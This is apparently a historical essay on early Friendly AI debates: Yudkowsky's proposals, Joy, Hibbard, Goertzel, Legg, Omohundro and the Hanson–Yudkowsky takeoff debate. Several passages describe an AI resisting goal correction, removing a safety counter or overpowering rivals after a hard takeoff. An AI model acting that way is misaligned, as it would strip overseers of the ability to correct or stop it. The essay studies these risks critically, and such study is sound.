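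A deeper difficulty is that the AI must use its goals to judge proposed changes to those goals. Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable. He thought that an AI with a sound core, one that really wanted to be friendly, could correct any number of surface errors. If the core is wrong, however, the AI may use it to reject the changes that would fix it. Designers would therefore need to get only a small part of the goal system right in advance, rather than every moral judgement, but the book gives no way to check that part before the takeoff.

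For the content of friendliness, Yudkowsky assumed a principle based on what each person wants. The AI should not cause involuntary pain or death, and it should try to fulfil people's requests. He did not regard this principle as final, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains that he later replaced this part of the theory.

### If the takeoff comes by surprise

All this would take years to design, and a program might take off before the design was ready. Yudkowsky pointed out that a takeoff becomes possible when a program has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting itself, regardless of how much work people have put into friendliness.

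Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had run a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko. Nobody had built such a system before, and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff turned out to be impossible. Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The reported chance was three in a million, but they took it seriously enough to write a paper with the calculations that ruled it out. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had given Eurisko similar thought. The comparison is uneven, because the physicists had equations that could answer their question, while no one in Lenat's position could have calculated whether a program would improve without limit.

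Yudkowsky proposed an "improvements counter" for primitive programs. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, and its programmers press a button each evening to confirm that all is well. If 50,000 improvements pass without confirmation, the program stops improving itself and alerts them. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a lot in an hour.

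If the programmers left at six in the evening and the rate of improvement then started to double every hour, the alarm would go off shortly after four in the morning. By then the program would be making more than 40,000 improvements an hour, so there would be less than a minute and a half between the alarm and the shutdown, which is plenty of time for an automatic switch but far too little for a person.

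Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or one that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000 improvements. He still wanted it in every self-improving program because it was easy to build and had ordinary uses. For example, programmers would not want to come back in the morning to a system they no longer recognised, even if it was no more dangerous than before.

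A more advanced AI might notice the counter and remove it as a fault, so it would need to understand why the counter was there. Yudkowsky called the resulting pause a "controlled ascent", in which the AI is able to take off but holds back while its programmers catch up on friendliness. It accepts the delay because it believes that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it unfriendly. Chalmers's later proposal to give early machines an aversion to creating successors has a similar purpose, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to agree with the reason for the pause.

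Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could fully understand the need for the pause would probably already be friendly enough to handle a takeoff of any speed. He hoped that a less developed AI could still accept the request to pause on its programmers' word. Even then, pausing stops being useful once the AI passes what he called the Bayesian Boundary, where it can predict everything its programmers would say and so learns nothing new by waiting for them.

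Competition also shortens the pause, because Yudkowsky advised that a controlled ascent be fast enough to keep a careless rival from taking the lead. He also worried about public panic. If a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the institute's adviser on friendliness, and he wanted the adviser to tell no one else, including him. People outside the project would then have had no say in such an important decision and no chance to catch an error the project had missed.

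### Computing power and careless rivals

The policy chapter moves from how to build a friendly AI to when to build one, and Yudkowsky began it with the choice between dangers. Bostrom had recently listed, in order of probability, eleven sudden disasters that might wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Yudkowsky feared that people would try to avoid such a threat and expose themselves to a worse one. In his example, one option carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Another offers a 5 percent chance of escaping all risk and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk. The second option's total risk is 85.5 percent, but it may feel better because it offers some hope of safety.

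Yudkowsky thought that AI should come before nanotechnology because a friendly AI would help people manage nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He had also argued in 1999 that AI should come first, but he now thought that only a friendly AI would serve the purpose.

Yudkowsky also thought friendliness had to be solved before growing computing power made AI too easy to build. Faster computers reduce the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI, he thought, because raw search can replace insight. Once the requirement falls to the level of the best research project, someone builds an AI. Faster computers do not similarly reduce the intelligence needed to understand friendliness, because a researcher still has to work out what a good goal system looks like. He therefore thought it best to create a friendly AI soon after AI became feasible, while only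 the ablest researchers could do it. He thought someone might even create an AI by accident with a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a worldwide network a million times as powerful.

The argument leaves out what people could learn during a delay. Faster computers may not make friendliness easier, but ten more years of research could, and Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory with time. On his account, delay is harmful if computing advances while work on friendliness does not. If both advance, the result depends on which moves faster, and he had no estimate of that. He also assumed that the most capable builders would be the most likely to see the need for friendliness. His own history gave some reason to doubt this, since in 1998 he had been confident that he could build a superhuman AI and had opposed giving it moral drives.

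A careful project also has to beat careless ones. Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take so little of the total effort that differences in talent and funding would matter more. That changes when computing power is so abundant that programmers can evolve an AI by trial and error. Friendliness would then take most of their effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. If each project had an independent 95 percent chance of taking friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them would do so is about 60 percent for ten projects and less than 1 percent for a hundred.

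### Relinquishment and regulation

A natural response to such a race is to call it off, as Joy (2000) had argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*. Bill Joy was a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". Small groups might also need only knowledge to use these technologies for mass destruction, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information.

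Joy expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. In his account, the robots become dangerous by multiplying and competing with people. This does not require an intelligence explosion, since it could happen even if each generation were only slightly more intelligent than the last.

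Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system to protect living things from runaway nanotechnology, but Joy answered that it might attack the living world itself. The only realistic choice he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons would have taken great effort to create but little to copy, so developing them would have created new threats to the country. Treaties in 1972 and 1993 extended the ban on biological and chemical weapons to other countries.

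Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" because humanity could not act as one. If it could, he argued, ending world hunger would be easier than stopping AI. A ban would bind the countries that obeyed it while computers kept improving elsewhere. AI would then come within reach of hostile states, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy by a founder of the Extropy Institute, objected on principle and compared Joy to the theocrats and autocrats who had attacked the free pursuit of knowledge.

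Joy himself wrote that the new technologies did not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that a ban would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, with losses of privacy that people would resist. Yudkowsky was right that these problems made a permanent worldwide ban unlikely. He was less convincing about partial measures, because a slowdown among the leading projects could still help if they were far ahead of everyone else and used the time well. His reply also does not address Joy's best point about biological weapons, that the leaders' research makes a danger easy to copy. That point applied to the institute, which was publishing its theory of how to build a seed AI, because a reader could use the theory and ignore the advice on friendliness.

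Yudkowsky rejected regulation for a different reason. He expected lawmakers to choose rules that sounded strict, such as unbreakable Asimov-style laws, which he thought would fail in a self-modifying AI. A court could not check what mattered, such as whether programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons for a moral judgement. By contrast, an inspector could verify that developers of self-replicating machines had encrypted the blueprints inside them, as Foresight's guidelines told them to. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring such honesty to one requiring well-organised code, because programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked organised.

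Yudkowsky preferred to trust that the best researchers would run the most advanced projects and would understand friendliness better than any committee. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But he also argued that faster computers let less able people build an AI, which implies that such projects will appear. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

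Yudkowsky recommended that people choose which technology they want to arrive first and help develop it, rather than try to stop any. He called this selective support, and its advantage was that a small group could begin without first winning political power. The institute had started its own project on this principle and wanted other projects to adopt friendliness too. It hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign confidentiality agreements and advise rival companies, but in 2001 it had no money for the post. Its only available expert was Yudkowsky, who could not sign such agreements because he expected to lead the institute's own attempt to build an AI.

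## 2001–2008: objections from other AI designers and the restated argument

The Singularity Institute hoped that other AI projects would adopt its ideas about friendliness, but few AI researchers in 2001 discussed superhuman machines. Bill Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who did, agreed with Yudkowsky that such machines were coming and could be dangerous, but doubted that anyone could, or should, solve friendliness before building anything.

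### Hibbard and the machine that loves people

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his alternative in February 2001, four months before *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted machines to have one basic emotion, an unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what those machines had learned into a more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. The more intelligent machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as existing programs predicted securities prices, and act on those predictions.

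This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by experience which actions bring reward. Hibbard thought it solved a problem that Yudkowsky's design did not. He argued that a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses until it has connected the word with the sight, sound and smell of a horse. Similarly, it cannot pursue altruism until it has learned what altruism is, and it needs some values to guide that learning. Yudkowsky had defined friendliness through a detailed analysis of most human minds, which only a superintelligence could carry out. A machine could learn to recognise a smile much earlier. Hibbard complained in 2003 that, until that analysis was possible, programmers could put in whatever values they liked.

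Yudkowsky (2003), in the email thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded that his theory was incomplete and agreed that this was alarming. He did not want a young AI to act in the outside world. If it had to, he thought it should follow its programmers' instructions, because they would understand the world better. This approach would limit the damage from poor early values but would not improve the values themselves.

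The two men disagreed more sharply about politics. Hibbard expected the most powerful AI to run on computers worth $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He thought the corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose values that served profit or military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to stop them, and an agency to monitor AI development. Yudkowsky replied that anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He argued that nobody knew how to give a machine any chosen values reliably, so a general who ordered a loyal machine would not get one. He also found it hard to believe that anyone who did learn how would use the knowledge for something "so small and mean". That hope is the weaker part of his reply, because technical understanding has seldom made people generous, and even a generous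 expert may work for a selfish employer.

Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. On his reading, Hibbard assumed that AIs were tools, that their power depended on the computing resources behind them, and that everyone would use much the same theory. Hibbard also assumed that no AI would come first, that none would rapidly improve itself, and that officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", by which he meant a hard takeoff. He did not worry about programs that could not set off such a process, even if they had large social effects and belonged to powerful organisations, and he might dismiss those as ordinary politics. In 2003, his case for solving friendliness first openly depended on an intelligence explosion.

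Goertzel thought the quarrel was fundamentally about speed, because only a soft takeoff would leave time for regulation and peer review. Hibbard (2003), replying in the same thread, expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. Difficult technical problems would remain, he thought, and a machine would need much experience to use its intelligence wisely. He thought governments would have time to act, and outlaw projects would fall behind because they had to hide their computers and staff.

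Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard supplied a draft, but answered that his argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. He put that likelihood close to 1 without a calculation to support it, and Yudkowsky had none for the takeoff he predicted either.

### Tiny smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), which became a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). In the paper, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure, in which a design does not do what its makers think it will.

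Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an old story, possibly untrue, about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees from photographs of trees alone. It does well on photographs it has never seen but fails when the army tries it. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a machine trained to value smiling people might similarly have learned to value something else. With enough power, it might tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

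In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network and had replaced his 2001 idea with a better one. He mainly argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness more accurately than people do, so molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, as Yudkowsky's own discussions of goals did.

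Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same exchange that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what the programmers wanted. The machine does not review its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. A superintelligence could know that a molecular picture is not a happy person and still value the picture, because its recogniser gives the picture a high score. He argued that training would not correct this in time, because a young machine cannot make molecular pictures and so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

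This is a good answer to the 2001 proposal, in which designers fix the recogniser before the machine becomes superintelligent. Hibbard's 2004 version differs in a relevant way, though Yudkowsky didn't think so. In that version the machine never stops learning who is human and who is happy, and the people it currently recognises as human reinforce this learning by agreeing with it. They could tell it that a molecular picture is not a person. But the machine might gain by influencing these people, and one error could spread. If it ever counted as human something that always agreed with it, that thing would help decide what else counted as human.

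Yudkowsky's smiley-face example also depends on the machine jumping from harmless to all-powerful. If its abilities grew slowly, it would probably first produce crude substitutes for happy people, such as posters or mannequins, while its designers could still mark them as mistakes and retrain it.

Hibbard later moved closer to his critics. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse* (Hibbard), includes a September 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", which refers to the column where he had published his original proposal. By that December, the Singularity Institute had given him a prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behavior and made him a research associate.

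### Goertzel's artificial toddlers

Ben Goertzel ran Novamente, a company trying to build a general AI, so he had a practical interest in whether to wait. He did not dismiss the danger, and the opening pages of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* include praise from him. But he thought people would come to understand AI ethics mainly by building and studying early systems.

He explained his plan most clearly in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and household robots, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use ordinary scientific methods to develop a theory from these observations. Humanity could then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build a limited "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race.

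The strongest reason for this approach is that a theory about machines that don't exist has nothing to correct it. For example, in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured intelligent systems as reward maximisers and then attributed the dangers of that design to AI in general. If he was right and the first powerful machines work differently, years of theory about reward maximisers may not apply to them. He also complained that people treated formal arguments that disaster was possible as though they showed it was likely.

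Goertzel had a further doubt about step 4, the claim that good goals do not come by default. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal and seemed "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel's remark gives no reason to expect a machine to share that standard. He presented the remark as an intuition and granted that his practical work kept goals separate from the methods for achieving them.

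The tank story answers the point about toddlers. While programmers are cleverer than a machine and can change it without its consent, it may behave well in every situation they can arrange. If it became superhuman, it would face situations nobody had tested and might resist correction.

Yudkowsky also argued in the 2008 chapter that designers could not put off working on friendliness until they had a powerful method, because the method might be unsuitable for building a friendly AI. Decades of work had made neural networks more powerful, but users still could not tell how they reached decisions. Programs that researchers bred by simulated evolution usually did what the researchers asked in the circumstances they tested, but might also do something else.

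This is a good reason to think about safety while choosing methods, but it does not show that theory alone can find a suitable one. Experiments could show which kinds of good behavior survive as machines become more capable. Those lessons would come in time only if the takeoff were slow enough, and Goertzel himself predicted a "semi-hard takeoff" in 2003, which he admitted "doesn't really bring much reassurance". In 2015 he expected the world to be transformed significantly less than 16 years after a human-level machine appeared. His plan would also need every project to stop at the same point while humanity made its decision.

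### Legg and the race

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, raised a more direct objection in a 2008 comment under Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted an extremely robust solution to friendliness before starting to build a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for a solution before it started building was unlikely to be first.

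Yudkowsky answered that friendliness could not be added to a design as a separate module. He saw problems of friendliness as problems of AI in which much of the range of possible solutions was ruled out as unstable, so working on friendliness already meant working on a design. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, wrote that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

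Legg said that none of this changed his point. Yudkowsky's small group was one of many, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Someone else would probably succeed first, Legg argued. In that case the group's work was unlikely to affect humanity's future, from which a commenter concluded that "we're all doomed."

Nesov was right that a project gains nothing by being first with a fatal machine, though a careful project that comes second may not prevent any harm. Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival is not always wrong, although people often use the argument in a biased way.

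Suppose a careful project has a 10 percent chance of winning the race, and its machine would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the project hurries, both figures rise to 50 percent. If a rival's machine would have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, hurrying reduces the overall risk from 82 to 70 percent. If the rival's figure is 60 percent, hurrying makes no difference, and below that it increases the risk. A project that exaggerates its rivals' carelessness can therefore decide to hurry when doing so makes a catastrophe more likely.

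Another commenter later suggested that if Yudkowsky finished his theory and somebody else finished the machine, people might combine the two. This would address Legg's point about timing but not his point about design, because a theory developed without that machine in mind might not fit it. Yudkowsky advised researchers to put rivals and "the ticking clock" out of mind, because otherwise they could not see what the problem required. In 1999 he had planned everything around such a clock. His advice may help a researcher think clearly, but it does not reduce the danger if somebody else finishes first.

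### The uranium pile

By 2006, Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, and he intended the 2008 chapter to replace it as the standard introduction to the subject. The chapter keeps the claim that an AI might improve very suddenly and adds a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December his team withdrew the last control rod far enough to bring k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons began to double every two minutes.

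The reaction grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons were late. Nearly all of them appear within about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the rest, fewer than 1 in 100, arrive some ten seconds later, which raises the average time between generations to around a tenth of a second. Two minutes then contain about 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. Without the late neutrons, a pile with the same k would have doubled its number of neutrons roughly every tenth of a second.

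For an AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement triggers. At k = 0.9994, a single improvement starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667 improvements, and then stops. At 1.0006, the average chain length has no limit as long as k stays there. Researchers making small, steady additions to a program could therefore cross the threshold without doing anything unusual. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed of an AI by the speed of AI research. The physicists took years to build the pile, but the reaction inside it ran on the timescale of neutrons.

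The comparison shows why a long record of slow progress is poor evidence that progress will stay slow, but it gives less support to the claim that takeoff would be fast. With a constant k, a pile's chain reaction grows exponentially, which is the case p = 1 in the growth equation and involves no increasing returns. It grows quickly because each generation is so short. If each round of self-improvement took a day, k = 1.0006 would give a doubling time of just over three years, and doubling every day would require k = 2. Having to wait for experiments or new chips would slow an AI's growth, as delayed neutrons slow a pile's. Its k could also fall as it used up the easier improvements.

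Fermi could also calculate k. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that he understood in advance the kind of process he was dealing with. In 2008 nobody could measure an equivalent number for a program, so nobody could tell whether AI research was at a stage comparable to the pile's tenth layer or its 56th.

### Unlimited power as a design assumption

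Yudkowsky responded to this ignorance by assuming that an AI's intelligence might jump by any amount. He thought this was the cautious assumption and that large jumps were probable anyway, and he wanted to discourage people from building AI they did not understand. His approach continued the 2001 rule of designing for the worst case. He improved on that rule by also requiring a plan to survive an AI that stayed near human level for years, if slow progress would be more dangerous for that plan.

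He also told designers to imagine that the machine had unlimited power and ask what it would do. Under any weaker assumption, safety depends on guessing which technologies a superior mind will fail to invent. This makes good goals the only essential protection. Barriers, monitoring and off switches are secondary protections that may help if the programmers have made a mistake, but a machine with harmful goals is safe only as long as it is unable to act on them.

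Nobody can run this test directly. Programmers can only watch a weak machine and infer what it would do with more power, which is the kind of inference that fails in the tank story. Calling the other protections "auxiliary" also undervalues them when a machine is near human level, since they may hold long enough for designers to find the mistakes in its goals. In a slow takeoff, most of the safety work could consist of finding mistakes this way.

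The chapter's view of political strategy follows from the same assumption about power. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He considered a plan unworkable if a single defector could ruin it. He thought a plan that needs a majority of voters or countries could succeed, but usually after decades of effort and with some luck. A local plan needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

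A majority strategy suits AI if no single machine can do catastrophic damage and many friendly machines can hold a few unfriendly ones in check. If the first machine to pass some threshold can overpower everyone else, a local strategy could work, because one good project could protect the world. But a bad project could destroy the world if it finished first, and the good project has no control over the others. Legg's doubt about who would finish first therefore applies to the local strategy too.

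### Gandhi's pill and a mistake that lasts

*The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gave a general reason to expect that the first machine would not outgrow an error in its goals, which would make the error more serious. A goal-directed system judges every action by its present goals, including the action of changing them, so it will usually count such a change as a loss. Omohundro imagined an arsonist who alters a book-loving machine so that it enjoys burning books. The machine's future self would destroy the books it now loves, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

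In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would be content with his new wishes afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take it now. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses the same example.

The same reasoning applies to a murderer. He would refuse a pill that would make him as gentle as Gandhi, because he would foresee that taking it would lead to fewer murders. Similarly, a machine with a mistake in its goals has reason to resist programmers who want to correct the mistake, and to build the same mistake into every successor. After a thousand generations, the machine might be far more capable than anything its programmers could have designed and still be pursuing the goal they got wrong.

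Omohundro described exceptions in which a system might gain by changing its goals. For example, it could adopt a taste for revenge and show it to an opponent to make its threats more credible. A system that wants to keep its goals may also fail to do so. If each rewrite carried a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goals, they would survive a million rewrites only about 37 percent of the time. Omohundro's argument is weaker for a program that has learned a collection of habits and has no clear goal to protect.

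A machine can preserve its goals without preserving the errors in them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat its stated goals as an uncertain description that its programmers could improve. Such a machine would have reason to preserve its openness to correction, but the designers would still have to get that openness right in the first machine.

If a takeoff leaves only one chance and the machine keeps its initial goals, designers who write down their own moral beliefs may make those beliefs permanent. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that no civilisation should leave a permanent mark on the next billion years. He pointed out that women could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and that people of the future would almost certainly find the present barbaric as well.

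In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky answered with a proposal for an AI that would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Programmers would specify a method for finding the goals rather than the goals themselves, but they would still have only one chance to get the method right, including whose wishes count and how much agreement is enough.

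Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". Yudkowsky hoped that a method fair to everyone would leave people nothing to fight over, but Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was still discounting the politics before the Singularity, when somebody would have to decide whether to use that method.

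## 2008–2014: does self-improvement bring increasing returns?

In 2008, nobody could calculate when a self-improving program would run away, the way Fermi could for his nuclear pile, so Hanson and Yudkowsky argued from history. That November, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, they resumed a dispute they had begun on the Extropians list ten years earlier. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

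Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, meaning software copies of human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programs that people had written from scratch. They disagreed most about whether one such program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

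### The team that did not take over the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People often use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to improve such a set rapidly in this way, keeping the best versions to itself, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that these loops of mutual improvement are common but usually run out of gains quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

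The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a wide community of builders and users.

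Engelbart's story is good evidence that a loop of self-improvement and a long head start are not enough for a takeover. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools sped up only part of the work. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its time on tasks it could do twice as fast with better software. With that software, the team works about 5 percent faster overall, and the next improvement arrives almost as slowly as the last. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate, comparing Engelbart to an investor whose bonds pay too little interest to buy many more bonds.

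Hanson's argument would be much weaker if a small team ever pulled far ahead of its industry using tools it kept to itself, but he could not recall a case of this happening.

### Three eras of growth

Hanson also argued from the long record of economic growth. According to his figures, quoted by Hutter (2012) in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming therefore made growth about 280 times faster, and industry another 60 times faster. A further jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In 2008, Hanson himself forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most.

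Hanson's forecast is very fast for someone on the sceptical side of the debate, since an economy that doubles every month grows a thousandfold in ten months. He accepted that machine intelligence could bring an enormous acceleration, but he expected it to spread through the whole economy rather than take place inside one program.

Two jumps give little basis for predicting the next one. Hanson recognised this, and put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that a trend becomes unreliable once the process that produced it changes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at a constant speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he saw no reason to expect the doubling to continue at the same pace.

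In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared his objection to one the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that if someone is about to change the causes of a pattern, a forecast has to be based on those causes.

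Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent causes. He wanted people to test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones, and economists had at least tested theirs. Yudkowsky accepted that comparing a new project with similar past ones usually works better than reasoning about it in detail, but only when the projects really are similar. People who compared AI with the past disagreed about what to compare it with. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one blogger chose earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

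Yudkowsky admitted that he could use his approach to predict that progress should speed up, but not by how much. When Hanson asked him to check his theory against past growth rates, he was surprised, because he had never thought that the theory ought to produce numbers.

### The loop that evolution left open

Yudkowsky's history had different turning points. He wrote in the debate that for billions of years after the Big Bang, complicated things arose only by accident. A star that burned for a long time did not pass on its qualities to other stars. Then a molecule, or a cycle of molecules, began to copy itself with occasional errors, and some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves. All the copies together would have weighed less than a mountain, but each success had become the starting point for the next. No one could have predicted this from trends in the earlier history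 of the universe.

The human brain was his other turning point. Evolution is slow. By his figures, a mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, which for people is roughly 19,000 years. But a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

Yudkowsky also used the evolution of the brain as evidence about returns. People have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees but get more than four times the practical benefit from their intelligence. If each improvement in intelligence were far harder than the last, evolution should have slowed sharply. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His announcement of the paper, *New report*,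 adds that brains probably grew because extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably due to better wiring.

None of this happened through recursive self-improvement. Better brains did not make evolution work faster. Farming, science and computers gave people better tools, but nobody could use the tools to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or redesign how they think. An AI could use its gains to make all of these changes to itself. Yudkowsky reasoned that if intelligence had improved steadily without this feedback, it should improve at an accelerating rate once an AI could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

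That inference is reasonable, but the fossil record is weak evidence for its premise. Skulls show when brains grew and by how much, but not how hard each improvement was to find. A richer diet could also have supported larger brains without any better wiring.

The contrast with chimpanzees could also support Hanson's view. A person who grew up without language or teaching would invent very little, so much of the human advantage may come from sharing what others have learned. The step from apes to people would then be an example of Hanson's accumulation of small insights. Yudkowsky's reading would gain support if research on the two species showed that a few changes in brain design explain most of the gap, and Hanson's would if it showed that most of the gap comes from the ability to learn from others.

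### Engineers who run on their own chips

Other members of the audience objected, as Sullivan had in 1998, that engineers already used computers to design computers. Yudkowsky answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date, or received computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes. He guessed that the pace of Moore's law would barely change, with a doubling taking 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because the speed of the engineers' computers was not what limited them.

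He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. They still need eighteen months of their own working time to double the speed of a chip, but by the outside clock each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's toy model. If y is the working time the engineers have experienced and t is outside time, then in suitable units

dy/dt = e^y

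The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. Chip speed then follows the growth equation with p = 2. If these engineers received chips six doublings better than their own, they would immediately work 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky tested for a strong loop in this way, by asking whether a change in the output would change the pace of research.

Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and asked anyone who did to correct him. One commenter answered that engineers had to simulate new chips before building them, and that 1998 computers could not run the simulations. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines could run most of them, though perhaps not those of the physics of new kinds of chip. Intel's engineers could have settled this part of the argument.

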